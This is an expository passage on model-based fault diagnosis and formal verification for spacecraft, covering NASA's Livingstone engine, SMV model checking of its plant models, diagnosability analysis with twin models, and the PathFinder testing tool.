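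The commands must work from every state that mode identification has not ruled out, so Livingstone can sometimes recover without identifying the exact fault. If the X-34 had a spare line around the two valves, opening it would restore the flow whether SV or PV was stuck. But if the switches were at fault instead, PV would already be open and the engine would get fuel through both lines, so a careful designer would include switch failure among the candidates.

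Williams and Nayak also require the chosen commands to be consistent with the current state. Without this condition, commands that contradict the state would count as reaching any goal, since everything follows from a contradiction. Livingstone uses one model for both diagnosis and repair, which saves work and avoids disagreements between two models. However, a mistake in that model can lead to both a wrong diagnosis and a wrong repair.

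### The cost of a complete answer

The good results on Newmaap do not carry over to every plant. Finding a hitting set with the fewest components is NP-hard, so every known algorithm takes exponential time on some inputs. Listing all the minimal diagnoses can also take too long. For example, 20 conflicts of two components each, with no component in more than one conflict, produce 2²⁰ minimal diagnoses, or about a million.

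Finding the conflicts can be just as hard. Reiter's theory allows first-order logic, in which no algorithm can decide consistency in every case. Livingstone restricts its models to a finite number of true-or-false propositions, so a complete test exists, but it may also take exponential time. Livingstone therefore uses unit propagation, a quick method that finds clauses with only one way left to be true and works out what follows. Unit propagation misses some contradictions, so Livingstone may keep a candidate it should have rejected, but these misses won't make it reject the true one. De Kleer and Williams make the same point about incomplete inference in GDE.

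Cutting the search short is more dangerous, because it can remove the true candidate. Lindsey and Pecheur note that engineers can adjust limits in Livingstone, such as the number or rank of the candidates it returns, to get an answer in time. In the circuit tests, Williams and Nayak stopped after ten explanations, or earlier if the next one was 100 times less likely than the best. Such a limit is reasonable when the probabilities are about right. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a broken switch in the two-valve plant at 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100. The failure of both switches then has rank 2, ahead of the failure of both valves, and a system that returns only the best rank will leave out the valves.

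Something similar happened with NASA's X-34 model when Lindsey and Pecheur simulated a solenoid valve that stayed open after a command to close. Livingstone returned five candidate diagnoses, but "valve stuck open" was not among them. In four, the microswitch that senses the valve's position had failed, and these differed only in the time of the failure. In the fifth, the valve had an unknown fault. Specialists corrected the problem by adjusting the ranks, which suggests that the correct diagnosis had been ranked too low to make the list.

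### Keeping track over time

A diagnosis system must also keep track of what happened earlier. An exact method would keep the set of all states the plant could be in. After each command, it would work out every possible successor, including those with new faults, and remove the ones that are inconsistent with the new readings. This set can become far too large, so Livingstone keeps only the most likely histories, called trajectories, and extends each by its most likely next steps.

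Livingstone may discard the true history because it looks unlikely at first. Suppose both switches in the two-valve plant are broken, and Livingstone has kept only the two most likely candidates, SV stuck closed and PV stuck closed. Then a sensor further down the line shows fuel flowing, so PV must be open. Neither remaining candidate can explain this, since a stuck valve never recovers in this model, and no new fault would help. The history in which both switches are broken explains all the readings and had a share of about 5 percent one step earlier, but Livingstone did not keep it.

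More memory would only postpone this problem. The algorithm in *Back to the Future for Consistency-Based Trajectory Tracking* (Kurien and Nayak, 2000) instead keeps a partial summary of the likely trajectories for as long as it agrees with the observations. If new observations rule the summary out, the algorithm goes back and revises its earlier assumptions. In the example, it could return to the moment after the "open" command and find the explanation with two broken switches. Lindsey and Pecheur report that the second version of Livingstone also tracks trajectories over time. Looking back also takes time, and a controller may already have acted on the wrong diagnosis, for example by firing a pyro valve, which it cannot undo.

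### Rules, models and learned detectors

Reiter contrasts diagnosis from a model with diagnosis from experience, the approach of expert systems such as MYCIN, an early medical diagnosis program. An experience-based rule for the two valves might be "if PV does not open on command, SV is stuck in 90 percent of cases". If that figure comes from years of maintenance records, it is better evidence than the equal weights in the example. Such rules are also quick to apply and easy to read.

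When several faults occur at once, there are too many possible situations to write a rule for each. Williams and Nayak give this as a reason for using models in spacecraft. In their Saturn demonstration, Livingstone and its companion programs brought the simulated spacecraft into orbit despite at least half a dozen failures, some of them unplanned bugs in the simulator. A model is also easier to change than a set of rules. If engineers replace a valve, they replace its description in the model and keep the rest, but with rules they may have to check every one that depends on the old valve.

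A fault detector trained on labelled sensor records can learn to name faults. If it is trained only on normal operation, it can flag unusual readings but usually cannot identify the broken part. Learning works best where data are plentiful and the physics is hard to write down, as with the vibration of a worn bearing, which a qualitative model would handle poorly. It is less suited to new spacecraft, which have few recorded faults and whose designers know very well how the valves and pipes connect. A learned detector also produces no equivalent of a conflict, a list of assumptions that cannot all be true, which an engineer can check by hand.

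A learned component could turn raw vibration data into a reading such as "normal" or "high", which a diagnosis engine could combine with the rest of its model. The modeller would have to treat the learned component as a sensor that can be wrong, with its own fault mode and probability. That probability may be hard to estimate, because a network's mistakes depend on how far current conditions differ from its training data, and several networks trained on the same data may fail together.

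## What do model checkers and diagnosis systems share, and where do they differ?

A model checker and a diagnosis system can work from almost the same model, and both search it for runs (paths through its states) that satisfy certain constraints. A model checker starts with a property and checks whether any run the model allows violates that property. A diagnosis system instead starts with the commands and sensor readings from one real run and searches for hidden faults that would explain them.

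| | Model checker | Diagnosis system |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A property that an engineer wrote in advance | Commands and readings from the plant |
| Runs to consider | Every run the model allows | Runs that fit the commands and readings |
| Known variables | All of them | Commands and readings only |
| Result | "True", or a counterexample | A list of candidates, likeliest first |
| Time of use | During design, when an answer can take hours | During operation, often within seconds |
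| Extent of the search | Exhaustive, if time and memory allow | Usually stops after the likeliest few candidates |
| Role of probability | Usually none | Sets the order of the search |

Most of these differences come from when each tool is used. An engineer can leave a model checker running overnight, but a spacecraft that has lost its fuel flow needs a diagnosis while it can still respond. Livingstone therefore stops after a few candidate diagnoses and uses probability to decide which to try first. Probability matters little in model checking, because a single violation, however unlikely, shows that the property fails.

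Diagnosis is harder because fewer variables are known. As Bertoli and colleagues point out, verification normally assumes the whole state is visible. A model checker can look up whether the solenoid valve SV is stuck, but a diagnosis system has to infer it from readings that several hidden states could produce.

### One valve in two languages

The best evidence that the models are alike is a translator that Pecheur and Simmons presented in 2000. It converts models from Livingstone's Model Programming Language (MPL) into input for SMV. In MPL, part of a description of SV could look like this:

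```
(defcomponent solenoid-valve (?v)
  (:inputs (cmd :type sv-command))
  (:attributes ((gas ?v) :type gas-flow))
  (closed :type ok-mode
    :model (off (gas ?v))
    :transitions ((do-open :when (open cmd) :next open)
                  (:otherwise :persist)))
  (stuck-closed :type fault-mode :probability 0.001
    :model (off (gas ?v)) ...)
  ...)
```

The same part in SMV would be:

```
MODULE solenoid-valve
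VAR
  cmd  : {open, close, none};
  gas  : {off, on};
  mode : {closed, open, stuck-closed, stuck-open};
INVAR (mode = closed | mode = stuck-closed) -> gas = off
TRANS (mode = closed & cmd = open) ->
      next(mode) in {open, stuck-closed, stuck-open}
TRANS (mode = closed & !(cmd = open)) ->
      next(mode) in {closed, stuck-closed, stuck-open}
...
```

Every variable has a short list of possible values. An INVAR line constrains every state, for example by ruling out gas flow through a closed valve. A TRANS line constrains every step, and next(mode) is the mode after the step. In both languages the components are synchronous, meaning they all take each step together.

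In MPL, any component may enter any of its fault modes at any step, so models leave the fault transitions implicit. SMV requires them to be written out, so the translator adds them. In the earlier two-valve model, a valve could stick only in its current position, but here a closed valve can go directly to "stuck open".

The translator is about 4,000 lines of Lisp, and the hardest part of the translation is matching names. MPL code can refer to a valve's flow from anywhere in the model, whereas SMV requires the full path through the hierarchy, such as ispp.inlet.valve-1.flow. The translator builds a dictionary of these names and also uses it in reverse, so that an engineer can read SMV's counterexamples in the terms of the original model.

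Translating software for a model checker by hand typically took weeks or months, while the checking itself took minutes or hours. Most programs also need to be simplified first, which can introduce mistakes. Livingstone models are already abstract enough to translate directly.

The translation covers only the plant model, not the Livingstone engine that reasons with it. Pecheur (2001), in *Symbolic Model Checking of Domain Models for Autonomous Spacecrafts*, estimates how many states a model of the complete system would have. The program that issues commands might have 10 to 100 states and the simulated spacecraft 10⁵⁵. Livingstone also stores a history, which could take about 10⁵⁵ⁿ states for *n* steps. The total is the product of these three numbers. Pecheur therefore treats the plant model as the program to verify and assumes that the engine is correct.

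This assumption may not always hold, because the SMV model follows the intended meaning of MPL and the Livingstone engine might depart from that meaning in some cases. Simmons, Pecheur and Srinivasan, in *Towards Automatic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, found it difficult to establish exactly how Livingstone works, and researchers at NASA Ames were still trying to describe it formally.

### Ready-made checks

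CTL formulas are easy to get wrong, so the translator can generate the most useful ones itself. Three of these checks apply to almost any Livingstone model:

- **Reachability:** the plant can get into every mode of every component. For SV, one of the formulas is EF (mode = stuck-closed).
- **Disjointness:** the conditions of two transitions from the same mode never hold at once.
- **Completeness:** in every mode, the condition of at least one transition always holds.

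Checks for disjointness and completeness catch mistakes that are easy to make in a declarative language, where each statement can look reasonable alone. Suppose a modeller gives SV's closed mode a second transition, "if the supply pressure is low, stay closed". When an "open" command coincides with low pressure, the valve must both open and stay closed. In the SMV version, only the fault modes satisfy both constraints, so the valve is forced to break. A search for deadlocks (states with no successor) would miss this mistake because the valve can always move to a fault mode, but the disjointness check finds it directly.

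If the modeller replaced the "otherwise" transition with "if the command is 'close', stay closed", neither condition would hold when there is no command, and the SMV model would not constrain the next mode. The valve could then open without a command or a fault. The completeness check would reveal this gap.

Pecheur describes another check, for functional dependency, which tests whether one variable determines another. In a fuel line, for example, the valve's position and the pressure in front of it might determine the flow. If the model allows two different flows for the same position and pressure, the modeller has probably left out a constraint. Proving such a violation takes two runs, and SMV reports only one, so the user has to set up a second search for the other. In an abstract in AAAI's 2001 symposium papers, the Kennedy Space Center team also reports a reusable check for dependencies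 between variables.

The translator can even carry over rough probabilities, although SMV has no built-in notion of them. It uses ranks like Livingstone's, and SMV adds up those of the components that have failed. An engineer can then check a property such as

AG ((*broken* ∧ *rank* < 3) → EF *working*),

which means that the plant can recover from any combination of failures more likely than about 1 in 1,000. Pecheur calls this approximate but notes that the original probabilities are approximate too.

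### What the checks found

The largest model had several thousand lines of MPL and came from Deep Space One, the spacecraft on which Livingstone flew in 1999. Pecheur and Simmons used the translator to check that the model's transitions were consistent and complete and that every mode was reachable. They found several minor bugs, even though engineers had already tested the models extensively by conventional means.

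Simmons and colleagues also checked models of the drive systems of two mobile robots, one indoor and one outdoor. Nobody had tested these models extensively, and their bugs were more serious than those in the Deep Space One models. Some transitions contradicted each other, others left cases out, and some modes were unreachable because their constraints conflicted with every mode of another component. The comparison suggests that the checks are most valuable early, before months of testing. But it covers only a handful of models, and the Deep Space One models may have been better to begin with.

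Engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center applied the translator to their model of the Martian propellant plant. They checked, for example, whether the plant could reach normal operating conditions and recover from failures. According to Pecheur and Simmons, the work exposed a mistake in how the model represented flow.

Ordinary SMV could check the early version of the model, which had about 10¹⁷ states, but ran out of memory on the later one, which had about 10⁵⁵. An enhanced SMV could check the later version by replacing variables whose values follow from others with formulas, which reduced the BDD variables from 588 to 379. Pecheur reports that checking the reachability of all 163 component modes then took 29 seconds of processor time and 64 megabytes of memory.

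The human effort was a bigger difficulty than the computation. With the translator, the engineers did not have to use SMV's syntax, but Pecheur still describes a steep learning curve for the developer in charge. Because a translator cannot decide which properties are worth checking, the engineers had to do so themselves.

### Why so many states take so little time

The results on the Mars plant depend on the unusual structure of diagnosis models. An ordinary parallel program has several processes that each follow a sequence of instructions, so some states lie thousands of steps from the start. A Livingstone model mostly describes passive parts, such as tanks, valves and sensors, which respond to commands but rarely impose any order on them. Every part can also fail at any step. A single state can therefore have an enormous number of successors, but no reachable state is far from the start.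 Three transitions were enough to reach every state of the Mars plant model for this reason.

The two-valve plant can also be scaled up to have many more states without needing more steps to reach them all. Twenty independent copies of it would have 24²⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁷, hidden states after the first step, but three steps would still be enough to reach every reachable state.

SPIN would have to generate those successors one at a time. SMV can represent them all with a fairly short formula, because the model places few restrictions on how the parts' values can combine. It completes the search in a few rounds.

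Pecheur reports that on a small robot model for the planner that flew with Livingstone, the symbolic model checker SMV took 0.05 seconds, while the explicit model checkers SPIN and Murphi each took about 30 seconds. Part of the gap arose because the planner's constraints translate directly into SMV's language but need a large loop in the other two. However, the X-34 propulsion model showed that BDDs are not always the best symbolic method.

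### Diagnosis by model checker

Since the models are so alike, a model checker can also produce diagnoses. Bertoli and colleagues show how to do this with bounded model checking. The formula for runs of *k* steps also needs the observation relation *λ*, so that it includes the readings *y*:

*S*₀(*x*₀) ∧ *λ*(*x*₀, *y*₀) ∧ *R*(*x*₀, *i*₁, *x*₁) ∧ *λ*(*x*₁, *y*₁) ∧ … ∧ *R*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *i*ₖ, *x*ₖ) ∧ *λ*(*x*ₖ, *y*ₖ)

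To verify a property, an engineer adds the condition that the property fails and leaves the commands and readings unspecified. To diagnose a fault, the engineer sets every command *i* and reading *y* to its recorded value. Only the hidden states remain unknown, and every solution is a history that could have produced the record.

A SAT solver returns any solution, not necessarily the most plausible one. If SV receives an "open" command and both of PV's switches still show PV closed, the solver might report that both valves have stuck and both switches have broken, which is possible but isn't much help to a controller.

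*A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Grastien, Haslum and Thiébaux, 2023) describes two ways to find the preferred explanations. A "preferred-first" search tests the simplest hypotheses first, starting with no faults, and moves on to less preferred ones until the solver finds a match. A "preferred-last" search starts with any explanation and repeatedly looks for a better one. For the two valves, either search would end with the same three minimal explanations as before: SV, PV, or both switches.

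Their theory extends Reiter's method from fixed circuits to systems that change over time. Reiter's diagnoses are sets of faults, but in a changing system the same fault can happen twice, and the order can matter. In a power network, a circuit breaker that opens can explain a later voltage drop on the line it protects. An operator who receives both alarms in that order may need to investigate only the breaker. If the voltage dropped first, the breaker can't explain the drop.

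A fault can recur any number of times, so there may be infinitely many hypotheses. The solver tests infinitely many of them at once, using a description such as "at least two breaker faults", instead of listing each one. When a test fails, the solver can return a conflict that rules out further hypotheses, much as Reiter's theorem prover did.

Grastien and colleagues tested the method on alarms from power systems and on records of business processes. Using a SAT solver, it solved most of the problems, including some that earlier special-purpose diagnosis algorithms could not. They say such a method took so long to arrive partly because no consistency test for changing systems was fast enough, and they compare this testing problem to planning or model checking. The results are good evidence that general solvers can now diagnose such systems, but weaker evidence that they can do so on a spacecraft,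 where the computer is slower and a late diagnosis may be useless.

### Diagnosing a counterexample

Diagnosis techniques are also useful in verification, because a counterexample shows what happened but not why. *Causality for General LTL-definable Properties* (2019) notes that counterexamples can be very long and contain many irrelevant events. A counterexample for the Mars plant would give values for hundreds of variables in each state, of which perhaps two would matter.

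Simmons and colleagues call this "essentially a diagnosis problem". Their approach loads the model and the counterexample into a truth maintenance system, a program that records which facts each conclusion depends on. When the program finds a contradiction, it traces the dependencies back to their sources. In the two-valve plant, suppose the property requires PV to open on command and the counterexample has SV stuck. The contradiction is that PV should be open but is closed. SV stuck, so no gas reached PV, and PV stayed closed. The switches don't appear in this chain, so the engineer can ignore them. The work was still in progress when they described it.

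In plant diagnosis, Livingstone treats its model as correct and searches for a broken part. An engineer with a counterexample from a model checker instead assumes that the property is correct and checks which lines of the description could contain a mistake in the model or the design.

Later researchers based explanations on causes. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) measures how similar two runs are. Roughly, an event caused the violation if the violation does not occur in the most similar runs without that event. If SV had not stuck, PV would have opened, so the sticking is a cause. If a switch also broke during the same run, repairing it would leave PV closed, so the broken switch is not a cause.

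Comparing runs like this requires the model. Ben-David and colleagues' tool examines only the counterexample and the property, which suits a verification engineer who didn't write the design. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) explains that finding the exact causes would take too long for interactive use, so the tool makes one pass and returns an approximate set. The approximation is reportedly right on all but contrived examples. Even a correct answer identifies only the values that mattered in that run, and the designer must still work out which line of the design produced them.

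Some researchers moved from explanation to repair. AAAI's list of papers from the 2001 symposium includes one on repairing concurrent programs by combining model checking with abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to an assumption that would explain it.

### Planning by model checking

A counterexample can also be a plan. An engineer who wants to know how to open valve PV can give a model checker the property that PV never opens. This property is false, and the counterexample contains the commands that open the valve. If the property were true, no plan would exist.

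Bertoli and colleagues explain that this works directly only when each command has one possible outcome. In the two-valve plant, the model checker can return a run in which no valve sticks, but the real controller can't choose whether one does. To find a plan that works whatever happens, the planner instead starts with the goal states and repeatedly adds every state in which some command leads only to states already in the set, until there are none left to add. Livingstone's mode recovery resembles one step of this search, because its commands must work from every state that diagnosis has not ruled out.

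No such plan exists for opening PV from its initial state, since either valve could stick first. An engineer would have to assume a limited number of new faults or give the plant another way to supply fuel.

Planning can also help with diagnosis. Bertoli and colleagues generated controllers for a model of the Cassini spacecraft to find out whether some condition held. These controllers choose commands that reveal the answer, whereas an ordinary diagnosis system can use only the readings it receives. Such a controller might briefly open SV to find out whether PV still responds.

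### Behaviour missing from the model

Neither method can cover behaviour that is missing from the model. Grastien and colleagues state that the model must allow every behaviour that is possible in the real system, and verification depends on the same assumption.

A model that omits leaks in PV can mislead a diagnosis system as well as a model checker. Suppose that in flight PV closes but leaks, both switches correctly show it closed, and a flow sensor further down the line detects fuel. In the model, a broken flow sensor is a much more likely explanation for these readings than a stuck valve and two broken switches. The diagnosis system will therefore conclude that the flow sensor, the only sensor that detected the leak, is broken.

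A diagnosis system at least receives data from the real plant. If the flow sensor had no fault mode and the switches could not fail, no candidate would fit the readings, and engineers would know the model was missing something. A model checker has no such data. Translating the Livingstone model into SMV doesn't help, because the SMV version also leaves out the leak.

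## Can a model checker show that a diagnosis system will find the faults that matter?

A model checker can settle part of this question. In slides on Livingstone PathFinder, a tool for testing Livingstone, Lindsey and Pecheur list three conditions that together should make a diagnosis correct. The model must be a valid description of the plant. The engine must correctly diagnose everything that can be diagnosed. The sensors must provide enough information to diagnose everything that needs to be diagnosed, a condition called diagnosability.

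These conditions need different checks. The checks on translated Livingstone models find contradictions and gaps within a model, but engineers still have to compare the model with the hardware. A model checker can decide diagnosability because it depends only on the model and the list of sensors. Checks on the plant model would miss mistakes in the engine, so Lindsey and Pecheur run the real program on many simulated failures. This also means they don't have to build a separate model of the program.

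### Critical pairs

Two runs of a plant can have the same commands and readings but end with different faults. No diagnosis system can then tell which run took place. Cimatti and colleagues base their account of diagnosability on such pairs of runs.

In a run of *k* steps, the plant passes through hidden states *x*₀, …, *x*ₖ. The diagnosis system receives only the observable trace

*w* = *y*₀, *u*₁, *y*₁, …, *u*ₖ, *y*ₖ,

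where each *u* is a command and each *y* is the sensor output at that moment. The engineer specifies a diagnosis condition, which consists of two sets of states, *c*₁ and *c*₂, that the system must tell apart. To ask about fault detection, *c*₁ can contain the states with a fault and *c*₂ the states without one. To ask about separating two faults, each set contains the states with one of them.

A diagnosis function takes the trace and what is known about the initial state, and returns the set of states the plant may be in. It is correct if this set always includes the actual state. It satisfies the condition if the set never contains states from both *c*₁ and *c*₂. The condition is diagnosable if some correct diagnosis function satisfies it.

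A critical pair is a pair of runs with the same trace, one ending in *c*₁ and the other in *c*₂. Cimatti and colleagues prove that a condition is diagnosable exactly when it has no critical pair. If there is a critical pair, either final state could be the actual one, so every correct diagnosis function must return both and therefore fails to satisfy the condition. If there is none, the function that returns exactly the states consistent with the trace is correct and never returns *c*₁ and *c*₂ together.

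This test is too strict if it is applied to every possible run. A stuck PV shows no sign of the fault until someone operates SV, so the fault would count as undiagnosable in almost any design. The engineer therefore also specifies a context, which has two parts. The relation Θ groups the initial states that the diagnosis system cannot yet tell apart. The set Σ₁₂ contains the pairs of runs to consider. Because it constrains pairs rather than single runs, the engineer can require the two runs in a pair to have different faults. The theorem holds within any such context.

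### Two copies of the plant

Model checkers search for single runs, whereas a critical pair has two. Cimatti and colleagues solve this by joining two copies of the plant into a coupled twin model. The copies receive the same commands and must produce the same readings, but their hidden states can differ. One run of the twin model is therefore a pair of runs that look the same from outside. For the two valves, the SMV version could be:

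```
MODULE main
VAR
  cmd   : {open, close, none};
  left  : plant(cmd);
  right : plant(cmd);
INVAR left.open_switch   = right.open_switch &
      left.closed_switch = right.closed_switch
```

A critical pair exists if some path of the twin model satisfies

Θ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ∧ F (*c*₁(*x*₁) ∧ *c*₂(*x*₂))

and stays within Σ₁₂. Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the hidden states of the two copies. In practice, the engineer gives the model checker the opposite claim, that the copies never reach *c*₁ and *c*₂ at the same time. Any counterexample is a critical pair.

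Suppose the diagnosis system for the two valves must separate "SV stuck closed" from "PV stuck closed". Both valves start closed and healthy, and each run may contain at most one fault. One command is enough to produce a critical pair:

| | Left copy | Right copy |
|---|---|---|
| Command | open | open |
| SV | sticks closed | opens |
| PV | healthy, stays closed | sticks closed |
| PV's switches | show closed | show closed |
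| Gas between the valves | none | present |

The two runs differ in the last row, but the plant has no sensor there. If the designer adds a pressure sensor between the valves, the twin model needs one more equation, left.pressure = right.pressure, which the runs in the table do not satisfy.

The sensor alone does not make the condition diagnosable, because a valve can also stick while the controller is giving no command. SV is then closed in both copies, the pressure is the same, and nothing shows which valve has stuck. The engineer can reasonably require a distinction only after an "open" command, when it affects what the controller should do next. The property becomes

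G ¬(SV₁ stuck closed ∧ PV₂ stuck closed ∧ last command = open).

This property is true if the pressure sensor is reliable. In the right copy, the only fault is in PV, so SV is healthy and has opened, and the pressure is high. In the left copy, SV is closed and the pressure is low. A reliable sensor would therefore give different readings in the two copies, which is not allowed in the twin model.

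Allowing two faults per run brings back other ambiguities. If both switches break and show PV closed while it is open, the readings are the same as for a stuck PV, including the high pressure. A designer who cares about that combination needs another sensor, perhaps for flow further down the line. The search for critical pairs can show which combinations a set of sensors leaves ambiguous, but someone has to decide which of them matter.

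### The X-34 experiments

Cavada and Pecheur tried the method on Livingstone's model of the X-34's main propulsion system during Cavada's four-week visit to NASA Ames. The model had about 800 variables. The twin model had nearly twice as many, which the researchers reduced to about 600 by merging variables that always have equal values. Cimatti and colleagues report that BDD-based model checkers gave no answer on the twin models within 24 hours, while NuSMV's SAT-based methods, which combined bounded search with induction, solved every problem in under two seconds.

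Cavada and Pecheur took their properties from the scenarios that NASA's engineers already used to test Livingstone, each of which involved a stuck valve. Without any context, every property was false. The counterexamples had only two steps and involved several simultaneous failures, so they showed little about normal operation. The researchers then added restrictions one at a time, checking after each whether the remaining counterexample was a real concern.

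A diagnosis system could tell whether a valve called SV31 was "stuck open" or "closed" if the stuck valve was the only fault. When the context allowed a second fault, NuSMV found a critical pair in which the microswitch that should show the valve open had also broken. The two faults together have rank 7, or a probability of about 1 in 10 million. Cavada and Pecheur then required this microswitch to work, without limiting the number of other faults. NuSMV showed that no combination of other faults in the model could hide the stuck valve, which scenario tests could not have established.

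The most interesting result concerned VR01, a valve that releases excess pressure from the liquid oxygen tank. A single fault, VR01 stuck open, could look the same as a healthy plant with the valve closed. In a real vehicle, such a fault could let all the oxygen escape unnoticed. Cavada and Pecheur spent a couple of hours going through the counterexample with one of the experts who had built the model, and traced it to a case in which the oxygen tank was not pressurised. The model lacked a constraint, so its pressure rates could jump to values that the real plant could not reach. Once the context required pressurisation, the fault became diagnosable.

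Cimatti and colleagues call this discovery "quite significant", because engineers had repeatedly tested the model. Cavada and Pecheur more cautiously write that they "did not find real bugs", and the expert told them that the unpressurised case did not arise in real operation. The experiment is good evidence that the method can handle a large model and expose an omission that testing had missed, but weaker evidence that it improves safety, because this omission probably would not have caused a wrong diagnosis in flight.

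NuSMV produced the result in two seconds, but people needed hours to interpret it, partly because the traces did not line up the variables of the two copies. An engineer who doesn't know the plant well could easily add a restriction that removes a real problem along with the irrelevant ones.

### Late alarms and missing sensors

The 2003 method checks whether a diagnosis system can tell two conditions apart immediately. Many faults take time to show, and a late alarm may still be useful. A leaking battery, for example, can keep a satellite's instruments running for a while before its charge gets too low.

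*Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) lets engineers specify whether an alarm is due exactly *d* steps after a fault, within *d* steps, or at some unspecified later time. In each case the alarm must be correct, meaning it never sounds without the fault, and complete, meaning it always sounds when the fault has occurred. For an exact delay, a critical pair is two runs that still look the same *d* steps after a given moment, although the fault was present at that moment in only one of them.

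Bozzano and colleagues also weaken the requirement that every run be diagnosable. Nobody can tell that a light bulb has burnt out until someone switches it on, and the same is true of a stuck PV. An engineer can instead require the diagnosis system to raise the alarm as soon as the observations establish that the fault has occurred, accepting that in some runs they never will. They give an algorithm that builds such a system from the plant model. Their tools supported two projects funded by the European Space Agency and produced a fault detection component for a satellite.

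We can also deal with the bulb by assuming that somebody will keep switching it on. Such an assumption is called fairness, and it excludes runs in which an expected event never happens again. If the controller keeps commanding SV to open, a stuck PV must eventually become apparent, although the delay may have no fixed limit. *Diagnosability of fair transition systems* (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2022) extends the twin model to cover fairness and to find delays long enough for a diagnosis.

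Under fairness assumptions, one pair of runs may no longer be enough to disprove diagnosability. Suppose a healthy pump always starts eventually but can wait any number of steps, while a broken pump never starts. After any number of silent steps, the pump could be broken, or healthy and about to start on the next step. The fault is therefore never certain, but each delay corresponds to a different healthy run, and no single healthy run matches the broken one forever. *Searching for Ribbon-Shaped Paths in Fair Transition Systems* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2022) handles such cases by looking for a path with a loop in the middle, which can represent infinitely many runs at once.

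Even published methods for checking diagnosability can be wrong. *Diagnosability under Weak Fairness* corrects a major flaw in an earlier approach to diagnosability under one kind of fairness. In *A remark on diagnosability verification*, Zhang (2026) found errors in a 2011 method that its developers had said needed no special assumptions. He gives a small model with a dead end and a cycle of unobservable events, in which the fault is diagnosable but the method reports that it is not. The 2011 paper suggested adding an unobservable loop at each dead end, but this can change whether a fault is diagnosable. Zhang also rejects the paper's claim of polynomial running time when several diagnosis systems with different sensors share the work. That problem is PSPACE-hard, so a polynomial algorithm is unlikely to exist.

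*A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010) explains that, for a single diagnosis system, diagnosability can be checked in time polynomial in the number of states. Standard model checkers such as SPIN can run the check, but it can still take too long because the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components, a problem known as state explosion. If a diagnosis is not guaranteed within a certain number of observations after a fault, waiting for more will not guarantee one. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) gives this limit as the number of states of the observer, a machine that tracks every state the plant could be in.

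Recent work also extends these methods to plants where timing matters. The 2026 edition of the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* describes a twin construction for models with real-valued clocks. A clock starts at the first fault in one copy of the model, and the other copy must stay free of faults until the clock passes the permitted delay. An algorithm can always decide whether such a pair of runs exists. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* (2026) handles readings that reach the diagnosis system late by adding a delay value to each state of the observer, which leaves the complexity of the check roughly unchanged.

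If a fault is not diagnosable, the designer needs to know which sensor to add. In *Symbolic Synthesis of Observability Requirements for Diagnosability*, Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues (2021) compute sets of sensors that would make the fault diagnosable and rank them by cost, by the delay before diagnosis, and by whether any sensor is redundant. They tested the method on aerospace models. For a spacecraft, this may be the most useful form of the analysis, provided engineers run it before the hardware is finalized.

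A diagnosis can also be correct but unhelpful if it includes faults that did not cause the problem. *Diagnosis of Runtime Property Violations* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues) gives an example with two rooms. The light in room A should be on whenever the switch is on, and the light in room B should be on whenever the switch is on and someone is moving there. The switch is on, nobody is moving in room B, both lights are off, and a sensor shows that the light in room B is broken. That fault is certain, but it did not cause the violation, since the light would have been off anyway. The relevant explanations are a broken light in room A or a broken switch. The method removes faults from a candidate diagnosis and checks whether the violation would remain in a similar situation, so that a recovery system can work on the right part.

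### Running the real engine

A proof of diagnosability shows that some correct diagnosis system could tell the faults apart. Livingstone may still fail to do so, because it limits its search and may contain programming errors. Lindsey and Pecheur built Livingstone PathFinder to look for such failures. Like a test, it runs the actual Livingstone program, but it explores a branching tree of situations as a model checker does.

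PathFinder connects Livingstone to a simulator of the plant and a driver, which supplies the next event from a script at each step. Commands go to both the simulator and Livingstone, but faults go only to the simulator, because Livingstone has to infer them from the readings. The simulator calculates the new readings, Livingstone updates its candidates, and PathFinder compares them with the faults that the simulator contains. PathFinder then returns to a saved state and tries another branch.

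The script keeps the tree to a manageable size. In one example, it specifies three commands in a fixed order and one fault, chosen from a list of three, that can occur at any of four points. This script produces 12 complete runs. Someone writing ordinary test cases would have to prepare each run separately.

Lindsey and Pecheur define three tests for Livingstone's list of candidates:

- **Mode comparison:** the likeliest candidate must agree with the simulator on the mode of every component.
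- **Candidate matching:** at least one candidate must agree on every mode.
- **Candidate subsumption:** at least one candidate must contain no fault that is absent from the simulator. It may leave out some real faults.

For example, suppose SV has stuck closed after an "open" command and the open switch has broken without any visible effect. If Livingstone lists "PV stuck closed" first and "SV stuck closed" second, the result fails mode comparison because the first candidate is wrong. It also fails candidate matching because neither candidate includes the broken switch. It passes candidate subsumption because of the second candidate, since the only fault it names is real.

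Lindsey and Pecheur applied PathFinder to PITEX, a larger version of the X-34 propulsion model with 535 components. They give the size of its state space as about 10⁵⁵ in their paper and 10³³ in their slides, both far too large to cover by running a program. Their baseline script combined one normal scenario with 29 failure scenarios from the application team's tests. Their second, larger script, which they call random, combined a sequence of commands with a choice of faults.

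| Script | States | Test | Errors | Non-trivial errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 89 | Matching | 27 | 4 |
| Baseline | 89 | Subsumption | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 10,216 | Matching | 9,621 | 137 |
| Random | 10,216 | Subsumption | 5 | 5 |

Nearly all of the 9,621 matching errors were trivial. In these cases, a valve had stuck but nothing had yet revealed it, so Livingstone reported no fault, as any diagnosis system should. The errors therefore do not show that Livingstone was usually wrong, because candidate matching requires diagnoses that the sensor data cannot support.

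Candidate subsumption gives a list short enough for a person to examine, and Lindsey and Pecheur found it the most useful of the three. However, a candidate with no faults always passes, so a version of Livingstone that never reported a fault would pass every time. The test detects wrongly reported faults but not missed ones, which may be more dangerous in a propulsion system. It also passed 132 of the 137 non-trivial mismatches. A better test would combine PathFinder with the twin model and report a missed fault only where the readings are enough to reveal it.

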